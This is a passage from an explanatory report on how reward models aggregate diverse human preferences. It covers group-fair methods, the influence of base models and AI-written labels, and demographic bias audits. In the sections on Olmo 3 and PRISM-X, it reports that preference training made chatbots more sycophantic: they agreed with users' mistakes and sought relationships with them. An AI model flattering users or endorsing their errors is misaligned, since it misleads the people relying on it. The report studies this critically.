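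Chakraborty and colleagues instead train a separate reward model for each group. If the groups are unknown, an algorithm can find them by repeatedly assigning each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices and retraining each model on the people assigned to it. In the simulations, it sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. The researchers then train the chatbot with the reward model of whichever group is currently worst off. This idea comes from egalitarian ethics and gives the method its name, MaxMin.

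On the data with the two simulated groups, the MaxMin chatbot beat the original model in 57.5% of comparisons by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. A chatbot trained with a single reward model on the 10:1 mixture beat it in 55.1% and 45.1%. MaxMin did not make results worse for the majority in this test, though the test had only 50 prompts and GPT-4 was the judge.

Deciding which group is worst off is difficult because the scores of two groups have no common zero point. Subtracting 5 from all of one group's scores can make it the worst-off group, even though its members feel the same as before. Developers have to choose how to put the scores on a common scale, and that choice determines whom the method protects. Another difficulty is that a group united by contempt for another group could also qualify for protection.

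Small groups also supply little data, so their reward models are poor. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, address this by letting the groups share most of what the model learns. All contributors help to train a common set of features, and each group has its own small list of weights on them:

group's reward weights = shared features × group's own mix

The data from a group that supplies 1% of the total then has to determine only that group's mix. The theory assumes that reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the developer knows each contributor's group.

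They tested the method on school maths problems. Both simulated groups wanted correct solutions, but the majority wanted short ones and the minority wanted each step explained at length. The table shows how well the resulting chatbots satisfied the minority. Training with the groups' true preferences, which no real developer knows, would score 0.415.

| Minority's share of the data | MaxMin | SharedRep |
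| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Sharing helped a lot when the minority was tiny but did some harm once the minority reached 15%, probably because a group with enough data does better without features shaped mainly by other people. On film reviews, sharing gave better results at every minority size from 1% to 20%. MaxMin scored higher with a 1% minority than with a 5% one, which suggests that luck in individual training runs affected these results. Both tests were also designed so that the two groups had a taste in common, which is the situation the method is meant to exploit.

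MaxMin and SharedRep still produce one chatbot for everyone. Halpern and colleagues mention that one could keep several reward models and choose among them at random, which preserves variety across the population. But if 60% of people want secular replies and 40% want religious ones, randomly assigning replies in those proportions gives only 52% of people what they want on average (0.6² + 0.4²), while giving everyone the secular reply would satisfy 60%.

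Giving different groups different answers avoids this. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example in which half of the users value one answer at 1 and the other at 0, and the rest value them the opposite way. Any policy that treats all users alike has an average value of 0.5, while giving each half its favourite achieves 1. Brodkey and colleagues designed an algorithm that does this for overlapping groups, and tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08 with the algorithm, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Tailoring answers to groups reduces privacy, because the system must know which groups users belong to, both in training and when it answers them, and many people wouldn't want a chatbot to guess something like their religion, even if that helped it console them.

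### One reward model for each person

The logical end point is a separate reward model for each user. No single user makes enough choices to train one from scratch, so the usual approach uses the same few basic reward functions for everyone and learns how much weight each person gives each one.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, split each person's weights into a component that everyone shares and a personal deviation, then tested whether predictions got worse without the deviation. For 200 English-speaking contributors to Community Alignment, an existing reward model predicted 64% of choices, and fitting the shared component raised this to 67%. Removing everyone's personal deviations changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The deviations gave no reliable benefit on PRISM either. For newcomers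 who had made only five choices, personalising made predictions about 1.2 points worse than treating them like everyone else.

This result is surprising because both datasets were designed to record disagreement. It is probably the best evidence that a single score loses less than the theory suggests. The method can detect personal preferences when they are strong. For artificial users with conflicting preferences, a user's own reward function beat another user's by about 40 points. When the team added an artificial preference to the numerical descriptions of PRISM's answers, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%.

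But those numerical descriptions came from a reward model that had already learned a single score, and it may have discarded the features on which people differ. Adding a signal afterwards doesn't test whether it did. Eldagla and colleagues don't rule out weaker preferences, or ones that their method can't represent. Movva and colleagues found signs of individual taste in Community Alignment, such as a minority's preference for paragraphs over lists.

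Even personal reward models that worked perfectly would create problems. Halpern and colleagues warn that they could narrow what people read and reinforce their existing beliefs. A user who likes flattery would get more of it. Personalisation can also make social bias worse while representing more of the range of human values. In the earlier example of a joke that mocks a local minority, the 60% of people who enjoy such jokes would each have a chatbot that makes them.

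### What a single score has going for it

Developers who know all this may still reasonably choose a single score. A chatbot needs a default for when it has no information about the user, and a public summary of a medical study or an election result should probably read the same for everyone. Each alternative also requires value judgements about which groups count, how to compare them and how cautious to be. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that methods such as MaxMin and Nash learning make the voting rule more explicit, but that some of the underlying work is not yet settled practice.

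Many questions, such as whether a spreadsheet formula works, aren't contested. Where people do differ, Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the score still ranks answers by their average value if the differences are independent and have the same distribution for every answer. Those conditions may describe everyday matters of taste fairly well, but they fit the Pell Grant example poorly because one answer there matters enormously to a few people.

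A single reward model can also score answers differently for different people if they say what they want, because its scores depend on the prompt as well as the answer. It can learn to score information about grants highly when a student mentions that money is tight. The same applies when a user asks for short answers or mentions their faith. This relies on people knowing what to mention, and a student who has never heard of Pell Grants may not realise that family income is relevant.

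Finally, one answer can contain more than one view. A reply to a grieving stranger might mention both prayer and talking to friends, and because the Borda count favors broadly acceptable answers, it would help such a reply score well. The chatbot can't combine views this way when it must either comply or refuse, as with a request to write the mocking joke.

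## How much do the base model and AI-written labels shape the scores?

Two reward models trained on exactly the same choices by the same people can give noticeably different scores, beyond what noise would explain, if one starts from Meta's Llama and the other from Google's Gemma. Each begins as a language model that has already learned from a huge amount of text, and the preference data only adjust it. The scores therefore reflect the base model as well as the contributors.

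A typical reward model computes

score = w · h(prompt, answer)

where h is a long list of numbers in which the language model sums up the text, and w is a list of weights that turns those numbers into one. The weights are new, but h comes from the base model and training only modifies it. Thousands of comparisons between blunt and gentle answers can overrule whatever the base model implied about bluntness, but the base model has much more influence on subjects the comparisons never raise.

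### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, by Brian Christian and colleagues at Oxford, introduced a direct way to look for such leanings. The researchers had reward models score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is the unit of text a language model processes, such as a word, part of a word or a scrap of code. Gemma has about 256,000 tokens and Llama 3 about 128,000. Sorting the scores ranks every token, so the researchers don't have to guess which answers are worth testing.

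Two of the ten reward models tested came from one developer, who trained both on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest score to "LOVE", while the one built on Llama gave its highest to "freedom". "LOVE" came second in the Llama model, so the difference was one of emphasis. The models had less in common at the bottom of the list, where the Gemma model put mostly violent words and slurs and the Llama model put mostly broken code. Both also gave very low scores to words for some minority groups.

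Across all ten reward models, the base model alone accounted for about 27% of the variation in how much their rankings differed. This suggests that the base model matters, but it was also correlated with quality. The three models that ranked highest on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, were large Gemma models, and the next six were all Llama models. In an analysis that included both factors, leaderboard position explained far more of the variation than the base model did.

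### Freedom and love

In the follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian and colleagues expanded the questions from three to 54, half about the best thing in the world and half about the worst. They also used a word list that psychologists had developed to measure two broad themes, agency and communion. Agency words concern individual goals, such as freedom, success and ability. Communion words concern relationships, such as love, family and friendship. The team calculated the median rank of the words in each theme for each question and each reward model.

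The six Llama models ranked agency words, such as "freedom", higher than the four Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words, such as "love", higher. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing. If the models had simply given high scores to familiar words, they would have favoured the same words both times. The effect was medium-sized, with averages about 0.4 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d). Even the Llama models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring tokens, with averages of 3.67 and 2.33. The Gemma models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words.

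A second word list, covering five moral themes, gave less clear results. When the question asked for the best thing, Llama models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma models did, and Gemma models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same models also ranked the words higher when the question asked for the worst thing. Some of those differences may therefore reflect a tendency to rank certain words higher whatever the question.

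To find out where the split came from, the team compared how likely the underlying language models were to give each word as an answer. The same split appeared before any reward model training, both in the versions trained to follow instructions, which developers usually start from, and in the earlier versions trained only to predict text.

They also worked out which reward would turn one language model into the other. As the previous section explained, training in an idealised case multiplies a chatbot's old probability for an answer by e^(k × score). Running this backwards, the implied score of a word is proportional to ln(q/p), where p is Gemma's probability for the word and q is Llama's. The raw ratio gives silly results for words that neither model would ever use. If p is one in a billion and q is one in a million, ln(q/p) is 6.9, a huge score for a word nobody will see. The team therefore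 weighted it by the average probability:

weighted score = ½(p + q) × ln(q/p)

The rare word now scores about 0.000003. If Gemma answers "Love" 80% of the time and Llama 20% of the time, "Love" scores −0.69.

In a comparison of two small models, "Freedom" ranked first out of about 85,500 shared tokens and "Love" ranked next to last, ahead of only a formatting mark. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, ranging from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The gap mostly grew with size, so larger models don't seem to solve the problem.

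### The same data on different base models

Public reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own for a cleaner test. They started from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, and used the same settings and preference data for both. The data included about 77,000 pairs of answers from one dataset and between 13,000 and 106,000 from another. They saved a copy of each model after every 1,000 training steps.

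With the 77,000 pairs, the gap between Llama and Gemma was widest at the start, narrowed over the first four copies and then settled without closing. The preference data were clearly having an effect. The Gemma model's scores rose for "choice" and fell for "neighbors", while the Llama model's rose for "families" and fell for "accuracy". Using the other dataset made little difference, but using more data did:

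| Reward models compared | Preference pairs | Gap at the end of training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama and Gemma | about 77,000 | Narrower, but still open |
| Llama and Gemma | about 106,000 | Mostly faded |
| Qwen and either of the others | about 106,000 | Still open |
| Llama and Gemma, trained by another team | more than 630,000 | Still wide |

Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, leaned towards communion even more strongly than Gemma. On the 77,000 pairs, its gap with the others did not narrow and may have widened. The last row is harder to interpret because that team used a training method designed to preserve the language model's ability to write text, which may also preserve its leanings. The result shows that a large dataset does not guarantee the removal of those leanings, but ordinary training might have removed them with the same amount of data.

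When two reward models are trained on the same choices and still disagree, at least one of them misrepresents the people who made those choices. The experiment can't show which one, because nobody asked the contributors how they would rank freedom and love. A wider pool of contributors wouldn't settle this either, unless their choices included enough comparisons relevant to that ranking.

A large project could reach the threshold of 100,000 pairs, but most small ones could not. Even Community Alignment has only about 79,000 comparisons in English. It is unknown whether comparisons in Hindi or Italian would help correct a leaning in English. The threshold also applies to only two themes and one pair of base models, and other values may need more or less data.

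The tests used one-word answers, which people rarely ask a chatbot for. The earlier study found similar patterns in answers of several tokens, but those answers were still far shorter than a normal reply. The controlled runs also used small models, and the training curves come from a single question.

The base model still seems to matter when reward models are trained on much larger datasets. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, trained eight reward models on the same 26 million pairs. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version correctly predicted 77.3% of a set of Chatbot Arena votes, and the Qwen version of the same size predicted 70.6%, so the two must have disagreed on at least one pair in 15. Llama may simply have learned the task better, so the difference need not involve values.

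### Does the leaning reach the chatbot?

*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots instead of reward models and reached a similar conclusion. The researchers used scenarios from research on politeness. In one, someone who has baked a bad cake asks how it tasted, and the chatbot picks one of eight replies. From many such replies, they estimated how much weight a chatbot gives to being informative and to being kind.

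Researchers trained Qwen and Llama models in eight combinations of model, preference dataset and training method. Training on Anthropic's HH-RLHF, which humans labelled, moved both models further towards kindness than training on UltraFeedback, which an AI labelled. But Qwen generally stayed more informative than Llama on either dataset. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the two models' overall profiles did not converge. Each run went through the data only once, so longer training might have brought them closer. As a partial exception, when all the models learned from one shared reward model, they ended up projecting a similar balance between honesty and kindness.

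A base model can influence a chatbot both as its starting point and through the reward model. Suppose a base model is twice as likely to write "freedom" as "love", and a reward model built on it scores "freedom" 0.5 points higher. With k = 2, training raises the chatbot's ratio of "freedom" to "love" from 2 to 2 × e^(2 × 0.5), or about 5.4. The usual penalty for drifting too far from the starting point doesn't protect against this, because the starting point already favors "freedom".

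### Preference data without people

Many developers now get their preference data from AI models, so the choices may not come from people. Anthropic was early to do this on a large scale. *Claude's Constitution* (2023) explains that an AI model compared answers using a list of written principles and chose the less harmful one. Training used no human data on harmlessness. According to Anthropic's January 2026 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, Claude now uses its constitution to produce several kinds of training data, including "rankings of possible responses".

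Price is one reason to use AI-written labels. In *Lecture 7* of a course based on the RLHF textbook, Lambert estimates that one human preference costs $1 to $10 or more, and one from an AI model less than a cent. Lambert says AI feedback has become the default, but that the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. These companies don't publish the proportions of human and AI labels, so outsiders can't tell how much of a commercial reward model's training reflects human choices.

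Open projects are easier to check. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a family of open models that learn directly from preference pairs by DPO, without a separate reward model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* breaks down the pairs used for the 7-billion-parameter version. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged the answers in about 125,000 pairs. Another 125,000 automatically rank a large Qwen model's answer above a very small Qwen model's. The remaining 10,000 are longer conversations, which also rank a stronger model's answer above a weaker one's. No person chose between the answers in any of the pairs.

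People served mainly as checkers in building the Skywork reward models, which led seven public tests when they came out in 2025. In the first stage, human annotators and AI models together labelled about a million preference pairs. The second stage used no human annotation and supplied most of the 26 million pairs kept from an original collection of 40 million. More than 99% of the pairs in that original collection contain prompts or answers written by AI.

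Liu and colleagues found that filtering new data with AI models alone raised the average test score by 0.1 points, while human filtering raised it by 2.3. In a separate comparison, annotators improved the score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and two answers, and by 3.2 points when they also had AI-written guidelines for each case, search engines and other tools. With these aids, the annotators were mostly finding out which answer was correct or fitted the guidelines. That is useful for code and factual questions, which make up much of the data, but it doesn't record what the annotators themselves value. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol may fail to capture minority preferences.

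### What an AI judge passes on

Lambert repeats a rule of thumb that human preference data have high noise and low bias, and that the reverse is true of AI preference data. In the error formula from earlier in the report, an AI judge has little individual variance, but its bias does not shrink as it produces more labels. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) notes that GPT-4o alone rated all the answers in the preference data for Tülu 3, another open model. Those data therefore have one contributor, by the same measure that makes WebGPT's 56 contractors equivalent to at most 18 equal contributors.

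The same study found signs that an AI judge's preferences can spread to subjects the data rarely mention. Tülu 3's preference data contain almost no brand names. Yet where GPT-4o and Tülu's base model favoured different brands, preference training moved Tülu's recommendations towards GPT-4o's by 8 percentage points (90% interval 2 to 14). The effect is small and uncertain, and the researchers had to use a newer version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the data.

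Removing the AI judge doesn't necessarily remove the bias. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that Olmo 3 agreed with users' mistakes more than twice as often after preference training. Pairs made by the large-beats-small rule produced more of this sycophancy than pairs judged by GPT-4.1. No contributors took part, so their liking for flattery can't be the direct cause. The Olmo team found that both kinds of pair favoured longer answers, and limited the length difference in much of the data.

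An AI judge carries some human values because it learned from human writing and usually from human feedback. A new reward model trained on the judge's labels gets those values only through the labels. In the invented example at the start of this report, a reward model trained on a wide pool captured about half of the population's value differences. If that model then labelled the training data for another model, and 70% of the differences it captured carried over, the second model would capture about 35%.

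Broad human input could still have a large effect if developers used it to guide the AI judge. Liu and colleagues showed their AI models similar cases that people had already labelled, which raised the score by 0.9 points over AI labelling without those examples. A developer could take the examples from a representative panel, though someone would have to check whether the judge followed the panel on contested questions. Where the judge follows written principles, as at Anthropic, the people who write them have far more influence than any one labeller. A developer who wanted the public to have a say would then do better to ask people about the principles than to collect more comparisons between pairs of answers.

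## Do reward models trained on broader feedback turn out less biased?

No published study seems to have tested this directly by training one reward model on feedback from a narrow pool of people and another on feedback from a broad pool, while keeping everything else the same. Researchers have tuned chatbots on broad feedback, tuned them on feedback from one social group at a time, and audited finished reward models.

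### What a fair test would need

Both reward models would start from the same base model and learn from the same number of comparisons between the same answers to the same prompts. For example, 20 people could make 1,000 comparisons each for the first model, and 2,000 people could make ten each for the second. Any 20 people might be unusual by chance, so the researchers would repeat the test with several small groups. They would also need to test the effect of having more people separately from the effect of having more varied people. They could replace 20 programmers with 2,000 programmers in one test, and with 20 people drawn from the whole population in another.

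Sampling bias and social bias need separate measurements. Researchers could measure sampling bias by checking how well each reward model predicts the choices of a random sample of the target population. They could measure social bias by checking whether the model rewards demeaning answers or scores an answer differently because of someone's race or gender.

Controls this careful are practical. To test which tools helped the annotators of their Skywork data, Liu and colleagues had the same annotators label three similar sets of data with different tools. They had already checked that reward models trained on the three sets performed within 0.6 points of one another. A test of broad sourcing would instead keep the tools fixed and change the annotators.

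*PrefMoE* (2026) comes close to this design. It reports an experiment that increased the number of annotators from 10 to 100 while keeping the total number of comparisons the same. An ordinary reward model did modestly worse with more annotators, apparently because the labels no longer followed a consistent standard, while a model designed for mixed preferences performed about the same. But these reward models guided simulated movement tasks and were judged by how well the system performed them, so the result is not evidence about social bias.

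Other comparisons vary more than the breadth of feedback, which makes its effect hard to isolate. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (2025) tests image reward models for gender and ethnic preferences. Three of them share a base model but were trained on preference datasets that differ in more than their contributors. HH-RLHF and Community Alignment also differ in more than their annotator pools, which *MixDPO* (2026) puts at roughly 115 people for HH-RLHF and 3,196 for an early version of Community Alignment. In the test by Sana and colleagues, the panel supplied only a tenth as much data as the full pool.

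*The Ghost Annotator* (2026) finds that in content moderation, the number of annotators from a group did not predict how well models matched that group's judgements. The models stayed far from the views of annotators in sub-Saharan Africa however many of them had contributed. This is a correlation across existing datasets, but it suggests that adding annotators from a group may not be enough to make a model reflect that group's views.

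A shortage of suitable data may explain why the fair test is missing. In *BA-DPO* (2026), a study of biases that annotators share, the researchers say they know of no public preference dataset that both identifies its annotators and marks answers by race or gender. For one experiment, they had to invent 60 annotators and plant the biases themselves.

### Different panels pick different chatbots

PRISM identifies its contributors by pseudonymous ID. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific in late 2023. They matched the US and British samples, about 300 people each, to census figures on age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, they ran 33 separate national studies so that the countries with the most Prolific workers wouldn't dominate.

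Participants wrote their own prompts. The team asked each of them to have six conversations: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. At the start of each conversation, participants rated answers from up to four of 21 chatbots. Unlike InstructGPT's labelers, they had no guidelines on what made an answer good. They produced 8,011 conversations with 68,371 rated answers.

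PRISM is still far from representative of humanity. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it skews White, Western and educated, and that all its participants speak English. The American and British samples make up about 40% of participants, though the two countries have about 5% of the world's people. Only 10% of participants said they were not at all familiar with language models, a year after ChatGPT's release.

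In their third case study, Kirk and colleagues tested how much the choice of sample matters. They used a small panel's average ratings to pick one chatbot for everybody. Some panels were random draws of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the census-matched sample. Others had 100 members who were all men, all white or all 45 and over. To assess how well the winning chatbot suited the whole sample and the people outside the panel's group, the team measured its average rating and how often people had rated it best among the answers they saw.

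Smaller panels were more likely to pick a chatbot that suited the population poorly. In the American data, 100 men chose worse for the population than 100 people drawn from the whole sample, and panels drawn from a single group tended to make choices that left people outside that group worse off. This is good evidence that a broader panel reduces sampling bias.

Panels of 100 white Americans seemed to choose slightly better for the population as a whole than representative panels of 100, but their choices left non-white participants worse off. A likely reason is that the majority's preferences dominate the average, and a panel drawn only from the majority reflects those preferences with less noise. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white panel.

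Even a perfectly representative panel could not pick a single chatbot that most people would like best. The best chatbot for the American sample was the favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% if all four had been equally popular.

The experiment meets much of the standard for a fair test, since the ratings stay the same and only the panel changes. But the panels chose among finished chatbots, and the experiment didn't train a reward model. It shows that who is on the panel affects which chatbot wins, which is a simpler question than what a reward model learns from thousands of their comparisons.

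### Training on everyone's feedback

Two years later, some of the same people judged models trained on their own feedback. Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, brought back 530 participants from 52 countries. Each of them talked to four models without knowing which was which:

- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had already tuned on other preference data.
- The pooled model was the same Llama after further training, by DPO, on the choices of all PRISM participants.
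- The personalised model also learned a small set of numbers for each participant.
- The prompted model was an 8B or 70B Llama that received a description of the user along with each prompt.

Participants picked their favourite opening answer, continued all four conversations, and then rated and ranked the models. They also named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, though they did not have to pay it.

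| Model | Favourite opening answer | Odds of being picked, relative to generic | Rating out of 100, relative to generic | Weekly price, relative to generic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personalised | 31.8% | 1.46 | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.31 | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.80 | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

If people had chosen only between the pooled and generic models, odds of 1.31 would mean that about 57% preferred the pooled one. The gain was clear but modest, and it held on all the conversation topics, including emotional wellbeing, which the original study did not cover. Personalisation added little. The personalised model would beat the pooled one about 53% of the time, a borderline statistically significant difference, and its ratings were 1.5 points higher.

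People who wanted contradictory things did not make the pooled model worse for one another. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people may share more preferences than expected. They also point out that the pooled model had learned which answers suit which prompts, which would help someone who returned to the same topics.

Part of the gain came from longer answers. The pooled model's opening answers averaged 355 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model. Each extra 100 characters was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being picked, so 49 extra characters would predict an odds ratio of about 1.25 (1.57^0.49), which accounts for most of the 1.31 advantage. This estimate is rough because longer answers may also have other qualities people like. But when Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the pooled model's advantage shrank sharply, while the personalised model kept a significant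 lead over the generic one.

On a 10-point scale, an AI grader also scored the two fine-tuned models half a point higher than the other two for sycophancy and 0.63 points higher for relationship-seeking, which means acting like a friend rather than a tool. Participants rated answers higher when they showed either trait. With length and the other graded traits held constant, each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating 2.25 points higher. Being specific and concrete had a stronger association, at 4.88 points. The preference for sycophancy persisted even though the participants came from 52 countries.

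The experiment has no control model trained on feedback from a narrower group. To show that breadth helped, Kirk and colleagues would have needed to train another Llama on the same number of choices from, say, 300 British participants. If that model had also won 57% of the time, the variety of contributors would have added nothing. Kirk and colleagues credit most of the advantage to "fine-tuning on diverse human feedback in general", but they tested only the effect of extra feedback from these participants. The judges had also supplied part of the training data, so the result doesn't show how well the pooled model would suit people who had supplied none.

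*PRISM-X* offers modest evidence that broad feedback can bring a chatbot closer to what its contributors like. This evidence is indirect because the team used DPO, which doesn't train a separate reward model. The team also didn't measure how the models treat different social groups, so the paper offers no evidence on social bias.

The same study found problems with simulating the missing contributors, although doing so would be cheap. GPT-4o repeated the whole experiment, playing each participant based on their profile. It put the four models in the right overall order but identified the participant's own favourite only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. The simulated users also preferred subjects like work-life balance and universal basic income, while real participants brought up abortion, immigration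 and Israel and Palestine. Such a simulated pool would leave out much of the disagreement that a broad pool is meant to capture, though more advanced simulations may do better.

### One social group at a time

A more controlled experiment keeps the prompts and answers fixed and changes who rates them. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity, emotional awareness and stereotypical bias, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The prompts were all about gender, and the answers came from a model without safety filters.

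Groups rated the same kinds of answer differently. Men's toxicity ratings were 18% lower than women's. Black participants' emotional awareness ratings were 44% higher than white participants', and conservatives' were about 27% higher than liberals'. These percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the scale. People within each group also disagreed a good deal. Their agreement on toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 on a standard measure where 1 means raters always agree and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance.

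Ali and colleagues then trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants. They repeated this on seven base models and had GPT-4o-mini score the results:

| Training groups compared | Quality measured | Average difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women minus men | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberal minus conservative | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
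| White minus Black | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |

All three differences were statistically significant, which is good evidence that a model picks up some of its raters' standards. But the differences were fairly small. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the gap between the model trained on women's ratings and the one trained on men's.

Black participants saw more emotional awareness in the answers than white participants did, yet the models trained on Black participants' ratings scored lower for it. Those scores came from GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with human experts 85% of the time. They measure how well each model met GPT-4o-mini's standard, and the people whose ratings trained a model might have scored it higher. Testing for sampling bias would have required Black and white participants to rate the finished models.

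Ali and colleagues compared one group with another, not a narrow pool with a broad one. But their toxicity result suggests that broadening a pool can make a model more representative without reducing its social bias, depending on who was already in the pool. If a model trained on feedback from both sexes falls between the all-male and all-female models in toxicity, then adding men to an all-female pool would make the model more representative but slightly more toxic, while adding women to an all-male pool would make it more representative and less toxic.

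How the ratings were combined mattered more than the difference between women and men. Keeping every toxicity rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, averaging them by 0.229, and taking a majority vote by 0.158. Training only on answers that all raters agreed about reduced it by only 0.039, but this method had much less data because raters disagreed about 85% of the answers. A developer who recruited varied raters and then kept only the majority verdict could lose more than their variety had gained.

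### Whose choices do finished reward models match?

In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested nine reward models against ratings from PRISM participants, whose characteristics are known. For each pair of answers a participant had rated, they checked whether the reward model preferred the same answer as the participant. They then compared agreement rates across groups of participants. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement rates, for the models with the smallest and largest gaps.

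| Characteristic | Smallest gap | Largest gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 0.8 | 5.6 |
| Age | 1.0 | 5.4 |
| Location | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5 | 8.4 |
| Religion | 7.8 | 16.1 |

Gaps for location and ethnicity are statistically significant in nearly all the models, so some groups' choices match these scores less well. But a large gap can also arise by chance. The study divides religion into many groups, some surely small, so the largest difference among their noisy figures will be big even if the reward model matches every group's choices equally well. One model's religion gap of 10.1 points was well within the range of chance.

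Lower agreement with a group could mean that the training data lacked the group's distinctive preferences, which would be sampling bias, or that the group's members chose less consistently. Li and colleagues attribute it to the uneven global distribution of people who label data. That is plausible, but they had no records of who had labelled the data for these nine models.

Two of the models allow a partial comparison because they share a base model but learned from different preference data. One had a location gap of 8.1 points and a religion gap of 14.9, while the other had gaps of 5.1 and 9.9. So the preference data can change how evenly a reward model serves different groups. It is impossible to tell whether the breadth of the contributor pool made the difference, because the two datasets were not matched in other respects.

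Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, compared seven reward models with public opinion instead of ratings of chatbots. One source was 493 questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of Americans. Elle had each reward model score every possible reply to a question and turned the scores into percentages:

share for a reply = e^score / sum of e^score over all the replies

The closer these percentages were to a group's real answers, the higher the model's alignment with that group, up to a maximum of 1.

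A reward model can do well on this measure without favouring any reply. Suppose a question has three replies, ordered from good to bad, and the public splits 50%, 30% and 20% between them. A model that scores all three equally gives each a probability of one third, for an alignment of 0.85. A model that strongly favours the most popular reply gives them probabilities of nearly 100%, 0% and 0%, for an alignment of about 0.65. The overall figures on PRISM, which ran from 0.73 to 0.93, may therefore reflect how far apart a model's scores are as much as which replies it favours.

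The order of the groups is more informative. It was similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education, and worst matched some religious groups and people with strong political ideologies. One would not predict this order from a pool of well-educated volunteers or contractors. It may partly be another effect of the measure, since reward models that score the possible answers about equally will best match groups whose answers are evenly spread.

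Three of the seven models came from OpenAssistant, but they aren't a reliable test of open volunteering because they may also have been trained on data from other sources. Elle's list of models gives exact versions but not training data. At least two of the others, UltraRM and Starling, came out of projects that relied on feedback from AI. The seven also differ in base model and size, so the audit can't show what broad sourcing contributed to any of them.

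### Stereotypes and group viewpoints

Elle also tested the seven models for social bias. In one example from a question set called BBQ, a Christian and a Muslim run from the scene of a bombing, and the question is who probably planted the bomb. The right reply is that nobody can tell, unless the story includes a confession. Each item in another set, StereoSet, has a stereotyped sentence about a group, one that contradicts the stereotype, and one that makes no sense.

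On BBQ, one of the three OpenAssistant models leaned towards stereotyped replies, while the other two leaned towards saying that the answer was unknown. UltraRM was among the most accurate models on BBQ but consistently preferred the stereotyped sentences on StereoSet, so a reward model that does well on one test of social bias may do badly on another. Adding a description of a particular group to the prompt barely changed how well the models matched that group's opinions, and it made some of them more likely to reward stereotypes.

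Li and colleagues asked GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as members of various groups would, then scored the answers with a reward model. Answers from a non-religious viewpoint averaged −6.33, compared with −7.08 for a Muslim viewpoint and −7.23 for a Buddhist one. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the 0.9 gap between the non-religious and Buddhist averages means that the non-religious answer would win about 71% of the time. Answers from a non-binary viewpoint also scored below those from male and female viewpoints.

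GPT-4o wrote these answers while impersonating members of each group, though. If its answers as a Buddhist are clumsy or clichéd, a fair reward model should score them lower. A stronger test would use answers by real members of each group, matched for quality.

Li and colleagues also offer a repair, called FaRM (Fair Reward Modeling). It takes pairs of answers written from different groups' viewpoints and retrains the reward model to score them equally, with a penalty for changing the model too much:

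loss = (1 − λ) × (score of first answer − score of second answer)² + λ × (change in the model's weights)²

The setting λ controls the balance. At λ = 1 the model is unchanged, and at λ = 0 the easiest solution is to give every answer the same score.

FaRM reduced the average agreement gap between PRISM groups from 5.5 to 3.1 points in a Llama reward model with 3 billion parameters. It also lowered the model's accuracy on a standard test, from 91.6% to 81.8% for chat, from 92.7% to 87.5% for safety and from 94.5% to 86.1% for reasoning.

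Some of the improvement in fairness may result from this damage. A reward model that scored at random would agree with every group half the time, so the gap between groups would be zero. Li and colleagues report that agreement rose for groups that had been poorly matched and sometimes fell for those that had been well matched. Developers who use the method should check that the gains are larger than the losses.

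### The same answer for a different person

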